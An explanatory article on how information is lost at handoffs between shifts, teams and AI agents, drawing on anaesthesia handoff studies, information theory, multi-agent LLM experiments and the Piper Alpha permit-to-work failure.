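# Information loss at handoffs between shifts, teams and automated systems

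## What passes at a handoff and how it gets lost

A handoff transfers unfinished work, with control of it or responsibility for it, from one person, team or machine to another. British sources usually say "handover". Nurses hand off patients when a shift ends, control-room operators hand off a running plant, automated cars hand the driving back to a human, and software agents built on language models hand half-finished tasks to one another. The sender gives up the work, and the receiver takes it on.

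The receiver nearly always starts out knowing less than the sender did. This usually does little harm, because most of what the sender knew no longer matters, but neither party can be sure in advance which parts still do. Occasionally the lost information is critical, as on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, where a night shift started a pump without knowing that its safety valve was missing.

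### What counts as a handoff

The most useful definition of a handoff comes from hospitals. *What every intensivist should know about handovers in the intensive care unit* (Perez D'Empaire and Kajdacsy-Balla Amaral, 2017) uses a definition from a literature review by Cohen and Hilligoss, in which a handoff is an exchange of information about a patient between health professionals that accompanies a transfer of control over, or responsibility for, the patient. A radiologist who reports on a scan and a nurse who updates the family both pass on information, but these are not handoffs because no one takes over the patient.

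Control here means being in a position to act, and responsibility means being answerable for acting. They usually move together. But emergency department staff may take a patient up to a ward well before anyone completes the paperwork. The ward's nurses then have control, since they are the ones near enough to respond, while the emergency department is still formally responsible for the patient.

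Without the patient, the definition fits other kinds of work fairly well. At a chemical plant, the outgoing operator explains what is running and what is not, and the incoming operator takes over the panel at an agreed moment. When an automated car can no longer handle the driving, it signals the driver to take over. Control passes within seconds, and the driver has only the information they can gather from the signal, the dashboard and the road.

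An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools to run commands, read files or search the web. The results shape its next step. The model can work only from the text in its context window, which has a fixed size and fills up during a long task. Many systems then replace the earlier text with a summary, a process called compaction, and the model continues from there. Others start a fresh agent and give it a written brief. Either way, the model that continues the work has a short account instead of the full record, as an incoming nurse does.

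Some designers deliberately limit what passes at a handoff. *MarkovSim* (2026) describes a system for engineering simulations in which one agent writes a problem specification, a second turns it into a plan, and a third carries out the plan. The agents do not pass on their working messages. The third agent receives only the plan, not the specification, so it cannot access anything the planner left out unless the plan points to it.

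### The four things that pass

A review of nearly 400 articles found seven functions of handoffs, including accountability and social interaction, but no consensus on the main one, according to a summary on AHRQ PSNet, the patient-safety site of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. To trace what gets lost, it helps to separate four things: the present state of the work, the reasons and history behind it, the open conditions (whatever someone must do or settle before a given action may go ahead), and responsibility for what happens next.

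A hypothetical case shows why they need separating. A waterworks has two lines that add chlorine. During the night the operator shuts line B because its flow readings are drifting. She replaces the flow meter, but the drift continues, so she sends a sample from the line to the laboratory. She goes home at seven, so someone else has to ring the laboratory at ten and keep line B off until the result comes back clean.

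- **The present state goes missing.** The day operator believes that both lines are running. He sets line A to supply half the dose, and the town gets half the chlorine it needs.
- **The history goes missing.** He knows that line B is off. He looks at the drifting readings, suspects the meter, and spends the morning replacing a part that is three hours old.
- **The open condition goes missing.** He knows that line B is off and that the meter is new, but not that a restart has to wait for the laboratory. Demand rises at nine and he switches the line on.
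- **Responsibility goes missing.** He knows all of it, the phone call included. She took it for granted that he would ring, he took it for granted that she had arranged things before leaving, and nobody rings.

Some of these losses are easier to repair than others. The day operator could discover the present state by walking over to the pumps, but not the open condition, because a line waiting for a laboratory result looks exactly like one that is ready to run. Responsibility is an arrangement between two people rather than a fact about the waterworks, and even a flawless note can leave it unsettled.

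Notes between AI agents cover the same kinds of information, but unevenly. *Handoff Debt* (2026), a study of coding agents that take over interrupted tasks, includes a sample of the structured note given to the successor. The note lists the files the earlier agent changed, the last test and how it failed, the work so far, the "remaining uncertainty" and a recommended next action. It covers state and history well. The uncertainty entry comes nearest to an open condition, but it records a doubt about whether the change preserves existing behaviour, not a restriction on what the successor may do. The difference matters because *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) found that summaries passed between agents can turn a firm stop into a caveat.

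### Three places to lose a fact

The night operator might never mention the laboratory test. She might mention it at the bottom of a long page, where the day operator misses it. Or he might read it and be able to repeat it if asked, but still switch on line B at nine o'clock as demand climbs. These cases are worth distinguishing because each needs a different remedy, even though the result is the same.

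Perez D'Empaire and Kajdacsy-Balla Amaral distinguish omission from corruption by the sender. Omissions come from interruptions, disorganised information and relying on memory. Corruption comes from jargon, badly chosen words and cognitive bias, as when a clinician describes an unclear diagnosis as though it were established. Corruption is probably worse for the receiver, who may ask about a gap but will seldom question a confident wrong statement.

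More care by the sender helps only up to a point. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Handoffs and Handovers*, even a structured and fairly thorough summary may miss nuances that later matter. A sender can hardly know to include a detail whose importance nobody has recognized yet. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) makes this point about chains of AI agents, whose notes include conclusions but omit the observations that no agent could interpret yet.

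Passing on conclusions can fail even when the conclusions are correct. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives an example in which one agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type the customer received. If the types are independent and equally likely, each agent's correct estimate of the chance that they match is 50 per cent, whichever type it has seen. The agents learn nothing from exchanging these estimates, but would know whether the types match if they shared what each had seen. In a fuller version of the task, which added capacity and temperature limits, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while forwarding the specifications gave it in all 60.

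### The data processing inequality

Information theory, the mathematics of communication, puts a ceiling on what a receiver can get from a note. Call the fact in question F, the note N, and whatever the receiver ends up with R. Suppose that the receiver learns about F only through the note. The three then form what mathematicians call a Markov chain, written F → N → R, and the data processing inequality holds:

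I(F;R) ≤ I(F;N)

The mutual information between a fact F and a note N, written I(F;N), is how much knowing the note reduces uncertainty about the fact. It equals H(F) − H(F|N), where H(F) is the uncertainty at the start and H(F|N) is the uncertainty left once someone has the note. Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the two variables are independent (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes). In a chain from fact to note to receiver, the receiver, however clever, cannot know more about the fact than the note contained. Mahoney (2014) writes in *Information Theory with Applications* that as one moves along such a chain, "the only thing that can happen is you lose information".

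If a valve is equally likely to be open or shut, there is one bit of uncertainty about its state. A writer who gets the state wrong one time in ten produces a note with about 0.53 bits of information about the valve. If a second writer works from that note and also makes an error one time in ten, the new note is right 82 per cent of the time and holds about 0.32 bits. The inequality also allows for no loss, and a note can drop nearly all of a record and still keep everything that bears on F.

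### Splitting the loss into three parts

Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough*, apply the inequality link by link to a handoff between AI agents. Their chain is longer:

Z → C → M → Ẑ → A

Z is what the receiver needs to know in order to take the right next action. C is the sender's full context, M is the message, Ẑ ("Z-hat") is the receiver's internal version of Z after reading the message, and A is the action that follows. Everything is conditional on what the receiver can already see for itself, so a message earns no credit for repeating it. The total loss is the information about Z in the sender's context minus the information about Z in the final action, and it splits into three:

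- Externalisation loss, L_ext = I(Z;C) − I(Z;M): useful content that the sender had and the message lacks.
- Absorption loss, L_abs = I(Z;M) − I(Z;Ẑ): content in the message that the receiver does not take in.
- Closure loss, L_close = I(Z;Ẑ) − I(Z;A): content that the receiver has taken in and that does not become the right action.

The middle terms cancel in the sum, so L_total = L_ext + L_abs + L_close. By the data processing inequality, none of the three is negative. In this model, good work at one step therefore cannot make up for a loss at another, whether the loss comes from a bad message or from a reader who fails to act on a good one.

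The proof assumes that the receiver first works out what it needs to know and then uses that to choose an action. Ẑ cannot be observed directly in a language model, so Xie and colleagues measured two proxies: whether a model's output named the right target, such as the right file, and whether it then chose the right kind of action. They gave eight models the same stored messages so that differences between senders could not affect the comparison. DeepSeek-R1 named the right target 73 per cent of the time, and when it did, it nearly always chose the right action. GLM-5 named the right target 74 per cent of the time but chose the right action in only about 55 per cent of those cases. MiniMax-M2.5 named the right target 61 per cent of the time and chose the right action in 5 per cent of those cases.

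A typical error was choosing to read a file when the scorers wanted an edit. Reading a file before editing it is reasonable, so the scoring may account for some of this closure loss. Still, anyone who checked only whether the right content had arrived would miss a gap as wide as MiniMax's.

Absorption can also fail when a message holds everything the receiver needs, but in a form the receiver cannot use. Xie and colleagues prove this with a toy case. A receiver has to tell whether a number lies in the upper half of a range, and it can only compare the number with a cut-off. It never errs when given the original number. If the numbers are recoded so that the lower half get even codes and the upper half get odd ones, no information is lost, and anyone who can tell odd from even could still find the answer. But for a large range, the best cut-off does hardly better than chance.

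Chu and Shen saw a milder failure. They sent a model a complete table of 1,024 entries in a compact code, and it looked up the right entry in 22 of 25 cases. Given the same message and a larger allowance for reasoning, it got all 25, so the three errors came from how the model processed the message, not from missing information.

### Chains of handoffs

Small losses compound over a series of handoffs. Suppose that each handoff keeps 90 per cent of the facts, and that every remaining fact is equally likely to be lost at each handoff. After two handoffs, 81 per cent of the facts remain, and after five, about 59 per cent (0.9⁵). For 90 per cent to remain after five handoffs, each would have to keep about 98 per cent.

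The experimental study of such chains goes back to Frederic Bartlett, a Cambridge psychologist. In *Experiments on Remembering*, part of his 1932 book *Remembering*, he studied the combined effect of changes made by many individuals. One person read a story and wrote it down from memory, the next person read that version and did the same, and so on. Bartlett called this serial reproduction. His best-known material was "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American tale that his English readers found strange. It became shorter and more conventional as it passed from person to person.

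People forget over time, so some of the loss along a long chain may not come from passing the information on. *Bartlett revisited* (2014) compared participants who recalled a list of words repeatedly with others who passed a list from person to person. Memory researchers use this kind of list to provoke false memories: every word relates to a central word that is not on the list, as "bed" and "rest" relate to "sleep". Recall of the real words held steady for the lone participants but fell markedly along the chains. False recall of the central words was steady in both groups. As real words dropped out along a chain, false ones therefore made up a growing share of the list. The 90 per cent calculation leaves out this effect because it counts only missing facts.

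The calculation is too simple in other ways, and some of them make it overestimate the loss. Some facts are easier to lose than others. A striking fact that has survived one retelling is likely to survive the next, so losses may slow down after the first few retellings.

Receivers can also ask questions, which Bartlett's readers could not. Chu and Shen tested how much asking helps with a lookup task in which one agent held a manual of error codes and another knew which code mattered. Under a tight limit on message length, the answer was right in 74 of 100 cases when the first agent sent what it could of the manual without knowing the code, and in all 100 when the second agent named the code first. Asking made no difference when both agents knew the code from the start.

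Asking questions lets the receiver get information that the sender knew but left out of the first draft of the note. Under the data processing inequality, the receiver still cannot learn from the sender what the sender never knew.

The inequality applies only while everything the receiver learns comes through the sender, but a day operator can also read the log, and a doctor can examine the patient. Perez D'Empaire and Kajdacsy-Balla Amaral cite a study of an intensive care unit at night. Patients whose night clinician had not looked after them during the day had more tests and more changes of treatment, and fewer of them died. The study covered a single centre and found an association, so it cannot establish that the change of clinician prevented any deaths. But the result is consistent with the suggestion that the new clinicians noticed problems the day team had overlooked and so could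 not have passed on.

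## Deciding whether to hand over or carry on

Many handoffs are optional. An anaesthetist near the end of a shift can pass an unfinished operation to a colleague or stay until it ends. An AI agent halfway through a long task can brief a fresh agent or keep going. Handing over risks losing information, but carrying on has risks too, because people get tired and language models tend to become less accurate as their context windows fill.

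Some of the best evidence on whether to hand over or carry on comes from anaesthesia, because hospital and billing records show who was in charge of an operation and what happened to the patient afterwards.

### Changing anaesthetists during an operation

Researchers studied major surgery on adults in Ontario between 2009 and 2015. They used a billing code to identify 5,941 operations in which a replacement anaesthetist took over permanently, and compared them with 307,125 that had no such handoff. Within 30 days, 44 per cent of the patients with a handoff had died, returned to hospital or suffered a major complication, compared with 29 per cent of the others.

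Much of that gap has little to do with handoffs. Operations with a handoff lasted 321 minutes on average, compared with 199 for the others, and 42 per cent of them were urgent, compared with 28 per cent of the others. To make the groups comparable, the researchers gave extra weight to patients whose recorded characteristics (age, illnesses, type and length of operation) made them unlikely to be in the group they were in. After weighting, the rate of bad outcomes was 35.9 per cent with a handoff and 29.1 per cent without. The difference of 6.8 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 4.5 to 9.1) is about half the original gap and amounts to one more bad outcome for every 15 handoffs.

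Weighting cannot correct for things the records leave out. Suppose a patient starts to bleed unexpectedly in the third hour of an operation. The operation runs past the end of the anaesthetist's shift, a colleague takes over, and the patient later develops a complication. The bleeding led to both the handoff and the complication. Comparing this patient with someone who had an equally long operation does not solve the problem if that operation was always going to take that long. The Ontario records also lacked the time of the handoff and the experience of the replacement.

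Other records show a similar pattern. In *Association Between Handover of Anesthesiology Care and 1-Year Mortality*, a study of 102,156 heart operations in Ontario, patients with a handoff were more likely to die within 30 days and within a year. In *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes?*, Zou, Chen and Zhang (2026) combined 13 studies of past records and one randomised trial, with more than a million patients in total. Eight of the 14 studies measured deaths and complications together, and these gave an adjusted risk ratio of 1.44 (confidence interval 1.23 to 1.69), meaning the risk was 44 per cent higher with a handoff.

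That number is doubtful for two reasons. First, the studies disagree far more than chance would explain. The I² statistic, which estimates how much of the variation between studies reflects real differences, was 97.6 per cent. Second, the average is hard to reconcile with the results it combines. Six of the eight studies reported ratios of 1.12 or less for the combined outcome. The Ontario cohort's adjusted ratio was 1.23, and the highest main result, from 927 bowel operations at one American centre, was 1.44. An average of the eight should be lower than the highest of them. Some studies counted risk per handoff, so patients with several handoffs would have a higher total, but even four handoffs at 1.08 each multiply to only 1.36. Unadjusted ratios would be closer to the average, since Ontario's was 1.48. The smaller ratios in the individual studies are probably a better guide.

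### The HandiCAP trial

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets a handoff, so a patient who is bleeding is no more likely to get one than any other. HandiCAP assigned 1,817 seriously ill patients having major surgery at 12 German centres either to change anaesthetists during the operation or to keep the same one. Among the patients with a handoff, 30 per cent died, returned to hospital or had a serious complication within 30 days, against 33 per cent of those without. Nineteen patients died in the handoff group and 30 in the other. Both differences could easily be due to chance. None of the hospitals used a standard handoff protocol such as I-PASS, so such protocols do not explain why the trial found no increase in harm.

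The trial was too small to detect a slight effect. Its confidence interval runs from 6.8 percentage points fewer bad outcomes with a handoff to 1.9 points more, and an increase of 1.9 points would mean one extra bad outcome for every 53 handoffs. But the trial's limited power doesn't fully explain its disagreement with the Ontario result, whose interval starts at 4.5 points more. As an odds ratio, the trial's interval ends at 1.10, so it is consistent with the 1.08 and 1.09 that two American studies found, each with more than 120,000 patients. Much of the evidence is therefore compatible with either a small harm from the average handoff or no harm.

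The two studies may also have measured different kinds of handoff. HandiCAP's handoffs were planned, and the first typically came 144 minutes after anaesthesia began. Some of the Ontario handoffs would have happened late at night or during a crisis, with whoever was on call. Zou and colleagues point out that the supervisors who allocated HandiCAP's handoffs were not blinded. These supervisors may have picked a quiet moment or a strong replacement, which is sensible in practice but would make the trial less informative about hurried handoffs.

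Both studies measured a net effect. If one receiver never hears about a drug reaction and a better-rested one notices a problem that the sender missed, the two cases cancel out in the totals. HandiCAP was probably a weak test of relief from fatigue, since few anaesthetists are exhausted after two and a half hours. A trial confined to the end of long shifts might more clearly favour handing over.

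### Shorter shifts, more handoffs

American hospitals face the same choice when they schedule residents, the doctors in specialist training. Shorter shifts give residents more rest but require more handoffs. Three large trials compared shorter and longer shifts.

The FIRST trial, published in 2016, covered 117 surgical training programmes. Some kept the standard limits on shift length, while others let residents stay on to finish an operation or see a patient through a crisis, within the same weekly cap on hours. Under the flexible rules, 32 per cent of residents reported handing off patients with active problems, against 46 per cent under the standard ones. Yet the share of patients who died or had a serious complication was about the same, at 9.1 per cent under the flexible rules and 9.0 per cent under the standard ones. iCOMPARE (2019) tested a similar change in 63 internal medicine programmes.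 Deaths within 30 days were 12.5 per cent under flexible rules and 12.2 per cent under standard ones. After adjusting for the previous year's rates, iCOMPARE concluded that flexible rules were not meaningfully worse.

ROSTERS (2020) took place in six children's intensive care units, which replaced shifts of 24 hours or more with shifts of 16 hours at most. Residents made more serious errors on the shorter shifts (97 per 1,000 patient-days, compared with 79), but each also looked after more patients (8.8, compared with 6.7). The difference in errors disappeared once the researchers adjusted for workload.

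All three trials changed fatigue and handoffs together, so they cannot isolate the harm caused by handoffs. Hospitals also have to change both together, so the combined result is useful to them. In FIRST and iCOMPARE, the two effects were either both small or roughly offset each other.

### Fresh eyes

Besides allowing rest, a handoff may help because the receiver can catch mistakes that even a perfectly rested sender would miss. Someone who settled on a diagnosis at noon tends to interpret the evening's test results in light of it, while a newcomer is less invested in that diagnosis. This is consistent with the night-time intensive care study described earlier, in which patients with an unfamiliar clinician had more changes of treatment and fewer deaths.

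A study of 140,754 operations at an American centre, one of the 14 studies that Zou and colleagues reviewed, found no clear association between handoffs and complications or death. However, operations in which the anaesthetist took a break had slightly fewer complications or deaths (odds ratio 0.93, interval 0.89 to 0.98). A break involves two handoffs, one to the relief and one back again, so if lost information were the main influence, operations with breaks should have had worse outcomes than those without. The result is only suggestive, because staff may be more willing to take a break when an operation is going well.

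A newcomer who examines the patient has an advantage over one who only reads the notes. In *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) tested this difference with AI agents that assigned appointments to service providers. A planner working from short reports on the available providers got five of eight cases right, as did a fresh reviewer with the same reports. A fresh reviewer who could open the original records got all eight right, after reading 2.25 more records on average. Eight cases are very few, but the result has a clear explanation. The planner had already made the best choices its reports allowed, so the first reviewer had no reasoning errors to find.

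A second reading of the same reports could help if the planner is careless. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, suggest that a language model may check work better from a fresh context because it is less likely to share the cause of the original error. If a checker would normally catch 80 per cent of errors, but half of the errors have a cause that misleads the checker too, it would catch only 40 per cent. Anchan and Sen have not tested whether a fresh context makes these shared causes less common.

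### Why one agent should win in theory

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) makes a mathematical argument against AI agents handing over at all. It starts from the data processing inequality, which here means that the messages a chain of agents would pass on cannot contain more information about the correct answer than the single agent's full context.

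The same holds for errors. Take any method of answering from M. An agent that holds C could write M for itself, ignore everything else and apply the same method, and it would be wrong exactly as often. It might also find a better method that uses the rest of C. So the lowest error rate achievable with C is no higher than the lowest achievable with M:

P_e(C) ≤ P_e(M)

Ao and colleagues prove a more general version. They show that no network in which messages never loop back can outperform one ideal decision-maker who sees all the outside information that the agents receive. This holds for any bounded measure of how bad a decision is. A chain may do better than a single agent if someone in the chain runs a test or opens a file that the single agent never saw, but the improvement comes from the new information. In Ao and colleagues' own experiment, which added no new information, accuracy on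 multiple-choice questions fell from 90.7 per cent with one agent to 43.5 per cent with a relay of three.

Tran and Kiela also compared the two arrangements on questions that require several facts in sequence. They gave each the same allowance of reasoning tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. With 1,000 tokens, a single agent averaged 41.8 per cent and a sequential chain 37.9 per cent. Giving both ten times as many tokens hardly changed the gap, although two agents that debated each other nearly matched the single agent. When Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 1,175 of the questions both ways, the single agent got 124 right that the chain got wrong, but the chain got 72 right that the single agent got wrong.

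The theorems describe the best possible use of a context, which Tran and Kiela call "perfect context utilization". Real models fall short of this and can fail to use a fact in their context, as with the recoded numbers in the previous section.

Tran and Kiela tested what happens when the context is harder to use by damaging it. The single agent stayed ahead when they replaced 30 per cent of the tokens with random ones, but at 70 per cent the chain was clearly better, perhaps because working in steps helped it separate useful text from nonsense. Adding irrelevant sentences narrowed the single agent's lead but never reversed it. These tests show that the ranking can change, but not when it would change in ordinary work, where the context gets harder to use because the agent's own output piles up.

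### The attention tax and the handoff tax

Anchan and Sen offer a way to estimate the turning point. In their model, a task is a series of steps, and it succeeds only if every step does. Each step has a probability ε of failing, independently of the others. They convert this into a log-loss:

g = −ln(1 − ε)

When the probability of failure is small, the log-loss is nearly equal to it. For example, a 5 per cent chance of failure gives a log-loss of 0.051. The conversion helps because log-losses can be added over a task, while probabilities have to be multiplied. A task with a total log-loss of G succeeds with probability e^(−G).

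A single agent rereads everything it has accumulated, so its log-loss per step rises as the context grows. Anchan and Sen call the increase over a fresh agent's loss the attention tax. A fresh agent avoids most of it but incurs a handoff tax, the extra log-loss from having a summary instead of the full history, after adjusting for the difference in length. If accuracy does not depend on length, there is no attention tax, and the model gives the same result as the theorems, that one agent should do the whole job.

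In their worked example, an agent reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. The task statement takes up 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400, and a summary takes 300. The log-loss of a step is 0.002 plus 0.000005 for every token in the context, and each handoff adds another 0.02. These values are illustrative.

At step t, the single agent has 1,000 + 400t tokens to read, so its log-loss is 0.007 + 0.002t, which rises from 0.009 at the first step to 0.207 at the hundredth. A fresh agent that handles one transaction reads the statement, the summary and the transaction, which total 1,700 tokens. Its log-loss is 0.0105, or 0.0305 with the handoff tax.

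From step 12 onwards, the single agent is more likely to fail the next transaction than a fresh agent would be. But a chain that has handed over after every transaction has already made ten handoffs that cost more than they saved, and it needs time to recover. Adding up all the steps, the chain has the lower total when the number of transactions L satisfies

L > 2(0.02 + 0.000005 × 300) / (0.000005 × 400) = 21.5

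So the chain does better on ledgers of 22 transactions or more. This threshold is the length of the whole task, not the number of steps an agent should complete before handing over.

Handing over after every transaction is also wasteful. Anchan and Sen show that for long tasks the best number of steps per agent is about √(2h/λk), where h is the handoff tax, λ the log-loss per token and k the tokens added per step. Here it comes to 4.5. With five transactions per agent, the chain already has a slight advantage on a ledger of ten. The formulas give these chances of finishing without an error:

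| Transactions | One agent throughout | New agent every transaction | New agent every five transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83.5% | 75.3% | 85.4% |
| 22 | 51.7% | 52.2% | 68.0% |
| 50 | 5.5% | 22.2% | 40.8% |
| 100 | below 0.1% | 4.8% | 16.2% |

### Measuring the two taxes

Whether a model performs worse as its context grows depends partly on what counts as a failure. Anchan and Sen gave gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, 100 arithmetic problems after varying amounts of irrelevant prose, up to about 63,000 tokens. Its rate of wrong answers stayed between 3.5 and 6 per cent. But the instructions also asked for a final line in a set format. The model always included this line when there was no added prose, but omitted it from 25.5 per cent of responses at the greatest length, usually with the right number elsewhere in the response. A program that relied on that line would therefore record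 a steep decline that a person reading the answers would not notice.

They then built real ledgers for the same model. Some entries, such as the reversal of a deposit made several transactions earlier, referred to other entries only by name, so the agent needed either its history or a note. In the single-agent runs, the agent failed on 2.7 per cent of steps with less than 2,000 tokens of context and on 71 per cent of steps with more than 36,000.

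To measure the handoff tax, Anchan and Sen ran 12 transactions, then ran the next five both in the same conversation and in a fresh one that began with a note. They left out percentage fees because a wrong balance makes every later fee wrong. The agent that carried on failed 5.2 per cent of the remaining steps, while the one given a note of about 180 tokens failed 2.0 per cent. After allowing for the shorter context, and for a note that failed to carry the balance forward, the handoff tax came to 0.036, with a confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.18, which includes zero.

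From these measurements, the model predicted that a chain with five transactions per agent would overtake a single agent at a length of ten. Anchan and Sen compared the two on 100 ledgers at each of three lengths. The first four columns of results show how often every scored step was right and every note kept the balance intact, and the last two how often the final balance was right:

| Transactions | One agent, predicted | One agent, observed | Chain, predicted | Chain, observed | One agent, final balance | Chain, final balance |
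|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% | 0% | 10% |

The chain did better than the single agent at all three lengths, and no prediction was off by more than nine percentage points. The chain also processed much less input. At 100 transactions, it processed 200,000 tokens per ledger, compared with two million for the single agent.

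The experiment did not test the crossover itself. The shortest ledgers had 20 transactions, and the uncertainty around the predicted crossover ranges from 6 to 27. The predictions used no results from the chain, but Anchan and Sen settled the method of analysis after all the runs were complete, which makes the close fit less impressive. A stronger model would probably move the crossover. If its accuracy declines less in long contexts, it should carry on for longer before a handoff becomes worthwhile.

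The task also made it easier to write complete notes. Reversals and similar entries reached back at most 12 transactions, and the instructions required each sender to list the last 12 transactions and every open hold. The designers knew exactly what a receiver might need, but a nurse or a coding agent seldom does. When senders have to guess, the handoff tax will probably be higher. In the worked example, with a new agent for every transaction, raising the tax from 0.02 to 0.05 moves the crossover from 22 transactions to 52.

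## Recording unfinished work: logs, permits and the Piper Alpha disaster

Refineries, power stations and oil platforms run day and night, and their maintenance jobs often outlast a shift, so at every change of shift workers have to decide what to write down about unfinished work. Most of these sites keep two kinds of record. The log is a running record of what operators started, stopped, repaired or found wrong. A permit to work is a signed document that authorises one maintenance job and states what must stay isolated until someone signs the job off.

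A log mainly records the plant's state and history. A permit records that nobody may run the equipment while the permit is in force, and its signatures show who is responsible for the job.

### From opening a permit to closing it

Procedures differ between sites, but a job that runs past the end of a shift typically goes through seven steps:

1. Open the permit. The person running the plant and the person doing the job sign a description of the work, its location and its hazards.
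2. Isolate the equipment. Operators cut it off from electrical power and from the fluids in the pipes. They can simply close a valve, but it is safer to lock the valve shut as well, to close two valves and open a vent between them ("double block and bleed"), or to bolt a solid plate called a spade into the pipe.
3. Suspend the permit at the end of the shift. The maintenance crew leaves the site safe, tells the operators how far the job has got and returns the permit, which still forbids anyone to run the equipment.
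4. Display the suspended permit where the people who might start the equipment will see it.
5. Cross-reference it to any other permit that affects the same equipment, so that nobody can close one without learning of the other.
6. Reinstate the equipment. The crew refits what it removed and tests for leaks, and the operators remove the isolations.
7. Close the permit. Both sides inspect the work and sign, and the operators may then run the equipment.

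Suspending and displaying a permit matters mainly when one crew leaves work for another to finish. In *Shift handover*, the UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, therefore advises companies to plan maintenance so that it ends within one shift if possible. For longer jobs, HSE asks in *Why are permit to work systems important?* that the crew leave the plant in a safe state, with clear instructions for the next shift. HSE also cautions that issuing a permit does not by itself make a job safe.

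### Two jobs on one pump

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform about 120 miles north-east of Aberdeen, run by Occidental. Some of the gas it produced condensed into a liquid, mostly propane, called condensate. Two pumps, A and B, could force this liquid into the oil pipeline at about 75 times atmospheric pressure. One ran while the other was on standby. On the evening of 6 July 1988 the platform exploded and burned, killing 165 of the 226 people on board and two members of a rescue boat's crew.

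Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry, which sat for 180 days. Much of what follows comes from *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), a summary of his report by the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers. *Background to the Piper Alpha Tragedy* (Sylvester-Evans, 1990) set out the evidence shortly before Cullen reported. Sylvester-Evans's firm had investigated possible causes for the Crown, which presented its own conclusions to the inquiry.

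On the morning of 6 July the day shift had shut down pump A because the coupling between the pump and its motor was vibrating badly. The pump was also due for its two-yearly maintenance. Someone took out a permit for work on the pump.

Pump A had a pressure safety valve, which opens automatically to release fluid if the pressure gets too high. It was the last such valve on the platform still awaiting recertification, and the work was scheduled for that day because the pump was already out of use. The valve job got its own permit. Whoever arranged it presumably knew that it was connected to the pump job, but neither permit mentioned the other.

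The pump was also poorly isolated. According to Sylvester-Evans, the inquiry spent a long time on whether the shutdown was for the coupling or for the two-yearly maintenance, because some staff would have isolated the pump differently for each. The Crown concluded that the pump probably had electrical and mechanical isolation but no spade. Macleod and Richardson add in *Piper Alpha* that nobody had locked the isolation valves. To restart the pump, operators only had to restore the power, reconnect an air supply and press some buttons on a panel beside it.

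A lock could have made up for the missing cross-reference. If the crew working on the safety valve had put its own lock on pump A's inlet and outlet valves, anyone who tried to start the pump would have found the lock, whereas a permit only works if people look at it before they act.

Fitters from a contractor removed the safety valve in the early afternoon. Fitters normally bolted a blind flange, a solid metal disc, over each open pipe end, and Macleod and Richardson consider it almost certain that these fitters did so. Nobody tested the seal for leaks. Safety valves usually sit close to the equipment they protect, but this one was on the floor above, about 8 metres higher than the pump and 15 metres away, so that liquid could drain from it. Someone standing at pump A could not readily see the flange, which made it hard to notice that the valve was missing.

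### How the night shift missed the valve

The contractor recertified the valve but ran out of time to refit it. The crew stopped for the day rather than work overtime. Its supervisor took the permit back to the control room and suspended it without telling the operators what state the job was in.

Occidental's procedure should have prevented this. It required maintenance and operations staff to meet, inspect the site and sign the permit together. But crews returned their permits at the end of the shift, when the operators were busy with their own handoff. According to Macleod and Richardson, crews got into the habit of signing the permit and leaving it in the control room or the safety office. The supervisor seems to have returned the valve permit at the shift change. Rae, who worked on the platform, told a National Academies workshop that he sometimes went to the control room to get an electrical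 permit signed, found nobody there, and had a coffee until someone came back. He also did not know that anyone was recertifying safety valves.

The night shift might still have seen a suspended permit if it had been on display. Staff on Piper Alpha normally kept suspended permits in the safety office, away from the control room, and filed them by trade or contractor. This helped anyone checking which contractors had unfinished jobs, but was little use to an operator who wanted to know whether anything was missing from pump A and had no reason to suspect that a valve contractor was involved.

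Active permits did stay in the control room, in pigeonholes arranged by location. Even there, the permits for the two jobs would have been in different slots, because the pump was on the lower deck and its safety valve was in the gas compression module above. Filing by location is sensible unless one piece of equipment spans two locations. Without a cross-reference, an operator had to know the pipework well enough to check both slots.

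At the handoff between shifts, the outgoing operators told their replacements about the work on the pump but not about the valve, and neither the control-room log nor the maintenance log had an entry about it. Lead production operators did not go through suspended permits at the change of shift, and operators often left maintenance out of their logs. In a remark quoted by CCPS, one staff member told the inquiry, "It was a surprise when you found out some things which were going on."

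By then, probably no one on shift in the control room knew about the valve. A more careful conversation between the two shifts might not have helped, because nobody had told the outgoing operators the status of the job. That information was lost one handoff earlier, between the maintenance crew and the day operators.

### The decision to restart

At about 21:45, well into the night shift, pump B stopped and would not restart. Condensate was still arriving, and the level in the vessel that fed the pumps was rising. The operators would have to cut production unless they could start one of the pumps.

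The night shift knew that pump A was out of service for maintenance and that the maintenance had not begun. As far as they could tell, the pump was in one piece, with a coupling that vibrated. Macleod and Richardson think it was not unreasonable to consider starting it. The night shift's information was accurate, but it made the restart look safer than it was. If they had heard nothing about pump A, they might have gone to look at it.

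The night shift used the permit system before restarting pump A. Sylvester-Evans recounts that a production supervisor came to the control room, picked up the pump's permit and signed it off so that the pump could go back into service, and that the maintenance supervisor signed a little later. Two people therefore handled the permit before the restart, as the procedure required. If it had included the number of the other permit, both would have seen that number in time.

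The operators could not have known that the valve was missing without checking in the field (Lloyd's Market Association, 2025). Operations staff often closed permits without visiting the site. Even a careful visit might not have revealed the missing valve, because someone checking the coupling would have been a floor below the open pipe.

Just before 22:00 several gas alarms sounded, and then the compression module exploded. The inquiry thought that as little as 30 kilograms of condensate had escaped through the flange in about thirty seconds. The blast broke an oil line. The fire that followed ruptured the gas pipelines from neighbouring platforms one after another and destroyed Piper Alpha within hours.

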